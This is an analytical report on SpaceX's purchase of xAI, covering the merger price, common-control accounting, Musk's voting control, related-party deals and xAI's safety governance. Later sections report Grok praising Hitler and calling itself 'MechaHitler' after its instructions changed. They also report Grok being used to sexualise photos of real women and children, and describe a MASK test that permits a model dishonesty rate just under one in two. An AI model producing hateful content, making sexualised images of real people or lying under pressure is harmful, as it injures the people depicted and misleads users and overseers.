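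Common ownership, the usual defense of the deal, fully protects only investors who held the same percentage of X and xAI. Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Vy Capital all held shares in both companies. Prince Alwaleed, who said he and his company were the second-largest investors in both, had asked for the merger. But one database that Davis consulted listed four shareholders for X and 57 for xAI, so many xAI investors probably had no X shares to offset a generous price for X.

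xAI's original investors still made money. An xAI share was worth about $35 at the merger, assuming the 2.3 billion shares implied by the company's December 2024 valuation, and new investors paid $75.46 a share in January 2026. The rise may explain why Davis found no lawsuits, but it does not show that the split was fair, because the original investors would have gained more if X's owners had received a smaller share.

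### SpaceX buys xAI

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal valuing SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Both valuations come from unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but the exchange ratio of 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share comes from SpaceX's prospectus. Some staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share, the same price investors had paid in January. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives $527 for a SpaceX share, or $105 after the five-for-one split in May.

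The exchange ratio again determined which owners gained. xAI's $250 billion valuation entitled its owners to 20% of the combined company, compared with 11% if xAI had been valued at $125 billion. SpaceX's valuation mattered just as much, and it had risen quickly. In September 2025 SpaceX had agreed to pay EchoStar, an unrelated company, partly in shares priced at $42.40 each, adjusted for the split. At that price, SpaceX would have had to issue about two and a half times as many shares for xAI.

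This time each company had its own lawyers, with Sullivan & Cromwell advising xAI and Gibson Dunn advising SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026). That is an improvement on the X merger, but Musk still had a majority of the votes in both companies.

SpaceX kept xAI as a separate subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that this avoided an immediate repayment of billions of dollars of xAI's debt, gave shareholders a tax advantage and protected SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities (*The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, 2026). Even so, the city of Baltimore named SpaceX itself as a defendant when it sued in March 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok.

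### Data centres in orbit, or a lifeline?

Musk said he wanted the purchase to help put AI data centres in space. "In the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale," he said, as quoted in ICTbusiness' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*. SpaceX plans to make satellites for AI computing at its factory in Bastrop, Texas. But xAI could have hired SpaceX to launch its computers without a merger, as other satellite owners do. SpaceX's early spending was also for computing on the ground. Within three months of the deal, it had agreed to buy about $2.8 billion of gas turbines for its data centres.

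xAI's finances suggest a more pressing reason. At the end of 2025 xAI and X owed $22.0 billion, including the first Valor lease, while the rest of SpaceX owed almost nothing. The purchase even put SpaceX in technical default on a credit line of its own, because xAI brought so much debt with it. SpaceX had not drawn on the line, and its banks waived the breach a month later.

Still, xAI had just raised $20 billion and was not about to run out of money, so "lifeline" is too strong a word for February 2026. But the AI segment's capital expenditure was $7.7 billion in the next quarter, and at that rate $20 billion would last about eight months. xAI would soon have needed another large sum, and SpaceX could borrow far more cheaply than xAI could.

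### What common control does to the accounts

When a company buys an unrelated business, it normally records what it bought at current values. It records any excess in the purchase price as goodwill, which it must write down if the business does worse than expected. It includes the business's results in its own accounts only from the date of purchase.

SpaceX, xAI and X were under common control, because Musk held a majority of the votes in each. Accountants treat a merger of such companies as a reorganisation of one owner's property. SpaceX therefore kept the existing book values of xAI and X, recorded no new goodwill and restated its past accounts as if the three had always been one company.

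The restatement considerably changes SpaceX's reported results. Its rocket and satellite businesses made an operating profit of $3.8 billion in 2025, but with xAI and X included, the company shows a loss of $2.6 billion. Its 2023 accounts now include the write-down of the Twitter brand, although SpaceX did not own X then. Because SpaceX reports xAI and X together, investors cannot easily tell how each has performed.

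The $250 billion price of xAI does not appear on SpaceX's balance sheet, which showed total assets of only $102 billion at the end of March 2026. SpaceX has no goodwill from the deal to write down if it overpaid, so investors would miss one of the usual warnings of a bad purchase.

A price agreed under common control is also weaker evidence of a company's worth than one negotiated between independent parties, who can each push for a better price or walk away. Musk could set any exchange ratio he liked. The best outside evidence for xAI's price is the $75.46 per share that investors paid in cash in January, but those investors included Tesla and Valor, which have close ties to Musk.

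### What the June share price shows

In SpaceX's June 2026 offering, new investors were willing to pay $135 a share for the combined company, 28% more than the $105 implied by Musk's February figures for the xAI deal. X's former owners did especially well, as their $33 billion of shares would have been worth roughly $90 billion at the June price if they had kept them all.

SpaceX's share price values the whole company, so it cannot show how much xAI was worth. At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion. For SpaceX's earlier shareholders to have received fair value, xAI and X needed to account for about a fifth of that, or $350 billion.

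In May, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's computers, which made SpaceX's AI segment much more valuable than it had looked in February. By the third quarter the segment brought in half of SpaceX's revenue, so the purchase may have turned out well for SpaceX's shareholders even if the price was too high.

### A possible merger with Tesla

On 20 October 2026 Musk told analysts that a merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be "a good idea". Both companies had formed special committees to study it (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Why Elon Musk Wants to Merge SpaceX and Tesla*). Musk argued that the companies could work together more closely on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). He also said the merger was not certain (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*).

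*Musk wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) values SpaceX at about $2 trillion and Tesla at about $1.5 trillion. At those values, Tesla's owners would receive 43% of the combined company. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, objects that everyone's holding would shrink except Musk's. However, a smaller percentage of a larger company is not necessarily a loss. Musk owns about 40% of SpaceX, excluding shares he has yet to earn, and owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025. He would own about 31% of the combined company, which is less than his share of SpaceX but more than his share of Tesla.

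The ratio is a bigger concern for Tesla's shareholders. If it moved $10 billion from them to SpaceX's shareholders, Musk would lose $2 billion on his Tesla shares and gain $4 billion on his SpaceX shares.

Tesla made a similar deal in 2016, when it bought SolarCity, a solar energy company. Musk owned about 22% of each. SolarCity formed a special committee, but Tesla did not, because only one of its directors had no conflict of interest. Shareholders sued, and in 2022 a Delaware court ruled for Musk after examining whether the price and the process were fair. A merger with SpaceX would at least start with committees on both sides, and shareholders could compare its terms with each company's market price, which X's and xAI's owners could not do.

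## How Musk controls the company

For a merger with Tesla, Musk has to deal with special committees at both companies, but at xAI he has rarely faced anyone who could refuse him. xAI started with a formal duty to consider the public good, which lasted little more than a year.

### The public-benefit company

Musk set xAI up in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, as Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. A public-benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. xAI's purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. Nevada law defines a general public benefit in almost the same words, so the wording did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI.

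Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the directors had to consider how their decisions affected employees, customers, nearby communities and the environment. They did not have to put any of these ahead of profit. The company also had to give its shareholders a yearly report on the good it had done, measured against an independent organisation's standard. The law requires only the standard to come from outside the company, although The Decoder describes the assessment itself as an outsider's.

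Few people could enforce these duties. FindLaw lists directors, certain shareholders, owners of at least 5% of a parent company and anyone else given that right in the company's own rules. None of them could win damages for a failure to benefit the public. The directors owed no duty to the people who were supposed to benefit, so a neighbour of Colossus 1 could not have sued on this ground.

Ending a company's benefit corporation status takes a two-thirds vote of every class of shares, including those that normally have no vote. xAI had dropped its status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, for allegedly abandoning its public mission.

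### Who left and who arrived

All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. About half had left by February, when the company reorganised into four main teams. Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, who led work on image and video generation, left in early March, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing the business. Ross Nordeen, the last of the eleven, left later that month.

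xAI also lost two finance chiefs within nine months. Mike Liberatore left in July 2025 after about three months in the job. Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker who had worked on Musk's purchase of Twitter, left in April 2026. In the same reshuffle Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at Starlink, became xAI's president.

None of Musk's co-founders remains at xAI to argue with him, and the new president came from another of his businesses. The co-founders may have left for many reasons, and some went on to start their own companies.

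### More than four fifths of the votes

Since February 2026, whoever controls SpaceX has controlled xAI. SpaceX has two kinds of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Only Musk, his family and certain related entities can receive new Class B shares.

SpaceX gives two figures for Musk's voting power after the June offering. They differ because one includes 350 million shares he has options to buy, and they are based on share counts from different dates.

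| | With options | Without options (prospectus cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's Class A shares | 849 million | 849 million |
| Musk's Class B shares | 5,569 million | 5,219 million |
| Musk's part of all shares | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Musk's votes | 56.5 billion | 53.0 billion |
| All votes | 67.0 billion | 64.3 billion |
| Musk's part of all votes | 84.4% | 82.4% |

The orthogonal.info blog post *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026) quotes the cover of the final prospectus, which still had the 82.4% figure. When the offering closed on 15 June, SpaceX announced that the banks running the sale had bought all the extra shares available to them. That purchase lowered Musk's figure to 82.3%. The roughly 444 million shares needed to buy Cursor would lower it to just under 82%.

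Both columns include 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk has yet to earn. The board granted them in January 2026, subject to performance targets, and he can vote them in the meantime. Without them he would still have 78% of the votes.

Musk could also sell most of his stake without losing control. A Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so his sales would reduce the total number of votes as well as his own. If other Class B holders kept their shares, Musk could sell all his Class A shares and about 70% of his Class B shares and still have a majority of the votes, with 12% of the company.

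Class B shareholders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight seats. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Other people own so few Class B shares that Musk could keep these powers with less than 4% of the company. He can currently choose the other three directors as well, because he holds a majority of all votes.

Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards, and independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX uses some of these exemptions. Antonio Gracias, whose firm Valor leases chips to xAI, sits on the committee that reviews Musk's pay, although SpaceX does not count him as independent.

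Before the offering, SpaceX classified five of its eight directors as independent, including Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google. SpaceX noted that business between the two companies had not exceeded 5% of either one's revenue in any of the last three years. Google's new chip rental costs about $11 billion a year, which is more than 5% of SpaceX's revenue unless that revenue passes $220 billion. If Harrison no longer qualifies, only four of the eight directors are independent.

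### What other shareholders can do

When directors harm a company, shareholders can sometimes sue on its behalf to make them repay it. At SpaceX, the people suing must together own 3% of the shares, about 393 million, worth $53 billion at the offer price. Of the large holders that SpaceX lists, only Musk and the Valor funds have that many, so everyone else would have to form a group to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts the stake that Valor's Gracias controls at 4%, the second-largest disclosed.

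SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a group that sued would have to overcome the presumption in Texas law that directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith. It would also have to prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A conflict of interest is not enough by itself. In the SolarCity case, the Delaware court examined whether the price was fair, but in Texas an unfair price alone would probably not make Musk liable.

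SpaceX's bylaws require nearly all shareholder disputes to go to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. Shareholders must go to arbitration, where private arbitrators decide the case instead of a judge, only if another court makes a final decision not to transfer the dispute to the Business Court. In both court and arbitration, shareholders cannot combine their claims in a class action unless SpaceX agrees. Suing alone would usually cost a small investor more than they could win.

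Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, described a further limit in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). US law gives buyers a strong claim if a prospectus misleads them, but they must show that their shares came from the offering it describes. Once insiders' older shares start trading, they look identical to the shares sold in the offering. SpaceX sold 639 million shares in its offering and allowed existing holders to sell up to 911 million older shares two trading days after its first quarterly results. Anyone who bought after that would struggle to prove that their shares came from the offering.

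Shareholders can still put a proposal to a vote if they have owned $1 million of shares for six months and solicit support from holders of 67% of the voting power. They cannot reach 67% without asking Musk.

### Deals among Musk's companies

Musk moved resources between his companies well before SpaceX bought xAI. In December 2023 he had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100 chips meant for Tesla and give Tesla chips from X's later orders in exchange. He said afterwards that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on. If so, the delay may have done Tesla little harm, but Musk was still deciding for both companies which needed the chips more.

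xAI has since become a sizeable customer of Tesla:

| Purchases and rent | 2024 | 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, from Tesla | $191 million | $506 million | $303 million |
| SpaceX, from Tesla | $4 million | $147 million | $4 million |
| xAI, rent to Musk's property company | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| SpaceX, from Musk's security company | $3 million | $4 million | $2 million |

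xAI bought $269 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, in 2026. Tesla spent only about $6 million on xAI's services and advertising on X in 2025. SpaceX says its own agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would get. It doesn't say this about xAI's purchases, which are much larger. xAI may still have paid normal prices, since Tesla sells Megapacks to many other customers.

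SpaceX and Tesla have also invested in xAI. SpaceX bought $2.0 billion of xAI shares in 2025. Tesla's investment can be calculated from the 18,990,195 SpaceX shares it held in May 2026. Reversing the stock split and the merger's exchange ratio gives 26.5 million xAI shares, which cost $2.0 billion at the January price. In a November 2025 advisory vote, more Tesla shareholders supported investing in xAI than opposed it, but many abstained.

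Some Tesla shareholders think xAI should have belonged to Tesla. In June 2024 the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual investors sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They accuse Musk of founding a competitor and diverting staff and chips to it, and they want him to hand his xAI stake to Tesla. In August 2024 the plaintiffs asked the court to combine the case with two other suits about Musk's companies. The court had not ruled on the merits by the end of that year.

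SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to bring a similar case. SpaceX's charter gives up its claim to many business opportunities that come to its directors, unless they receive them solely in their role at SpaceX. Musk could therefore pursue many new ventures without offering them to SpaceX first.

Gracias has interests on both sides of the Valor leases. With 4% of SpaceX, the Valor funds lose about $4 as shareholders on an extra $100 of rent, while the leasing vehicle receives the full $100. Valor shares that money with the vehicle's other investors. Some of the proceeds of the June offering were already committed to repaying debt held by Valor, according to Fortune (2026). Gracias also sat on Tesla's board for 14 years and joined the boards of two more Musk companies, Neuralink and The Boring Company, in May 2026.

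Under a policy that took effect with the offering, SpaceX's audit committee approves or rejects related-party transactions above $120,000. These are deals with directors, officers, large shareholders or their other businesses. Committee members with an interest in a deal cannot take part in the decision. The policy approves some kinds of transactions in advance. It came too late to cover the purchase of xAI or the three Valor leases described in the prospectus.

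The committee started with two members, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, and had a year to add a third. Both are venture capitalists with long ties to SpaceX, and Jurvetson was a Tesla director from 2009 to 2020. They can refuse a deal, but Musk has enough votes to remove either of them without giving a reason.

### Who decided what at Grok

A scandal over Grok in July 2025 gives some idea of how Musk's control affects the product. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", after complaining that its answers were too liberal. Two days later xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

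xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. It had brought in old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. He had publicly set the direction, and the instructions followed it. But xAI did not say who approved them or whether Musk had seen the wording, so his part in the specific error remains unclear.

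From December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. In January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but the feature stayed free in Grok's app and on its website. X later said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

CNN reported that month, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had told staff a few weeks earlier how unhappy he was about restrictions on Grok's image tool. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures around the same time. CNN's account links Musk more closely to the safeguards than anything known about the July episode, but it relies on one source and does not show that he ordered anyone to remove a particular safeguard.

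### Safety rules and outside auditors

xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. It deals mainly with two dangers: people using Grok to cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons, and people losing control of the model. Grok has to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about such weapons. For loss of control, xAI uses MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and requires a dishonesty rate below one in two.

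A model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass. Neither limit covers antisemitic posts or sexualised images, so Grok could have met both limits throughout the two scandals. xAI wrote the framework and can change it. At the time of the offering, SpaceX's board planned only two committees, and AI safety is not among the main duties listed for either.

Outside pressure has increased since then. In September 2026 SpaceX and other companies signed voluntary commitments on AI with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could tell SpaceX's directors things that employees might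 hesitate to tell Musk, but a voluntary agreement gives neither the auditor nor the directors new power to overrule him.

### Is founder control worth it?

Defenders of founder control usually argue that it lets a company take risks that are slow to produce returns. When Google went public in 2004 with a similar class of ten-vote shares, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors that outside pressure pushes managers to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. xAI's spending fits this argument. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was almost four times its revenue, and a board worried about the next quarter might not have approved it.

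Speed is another advantage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that Musk was the only person he knew of who could have built Colossus so quickly. Huang has reason to praise Musk because Nvidia sells xAI its chips, but 122 days was remarkably fast. In its haste, xAI also put gas turbines beside people's homes before it had air permits for them.

Glenn Davis accepts that founder-led companies can create great value, but he objects that unequal votes protect managers from correction and tend to damage a company over time. The New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, and more than a dozen other signatories supported his objection. Davis's letter wrongly says the offering would raise Musk's voting power from 85.1% to 88.4%; SpaceX's own table shows a fall to 84.4%. Davis asked for a single class of shares or, failing that, a switch to equal votes within seven years. SpaceX's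 Class B shares have no expiry date, so Musk could still have his extra votes in 20 years even if investors no longer trust his judgement.

SpaceX disclosed Musk's voting power on the front of its prospectus, so it can fairly say that the new shareholders, who paid $135 a share, knew the terms. But Tesla's shareholders never agreed to give up the company's place in the queue for chips, and the people in Grok's images could not opt out by selling shares.
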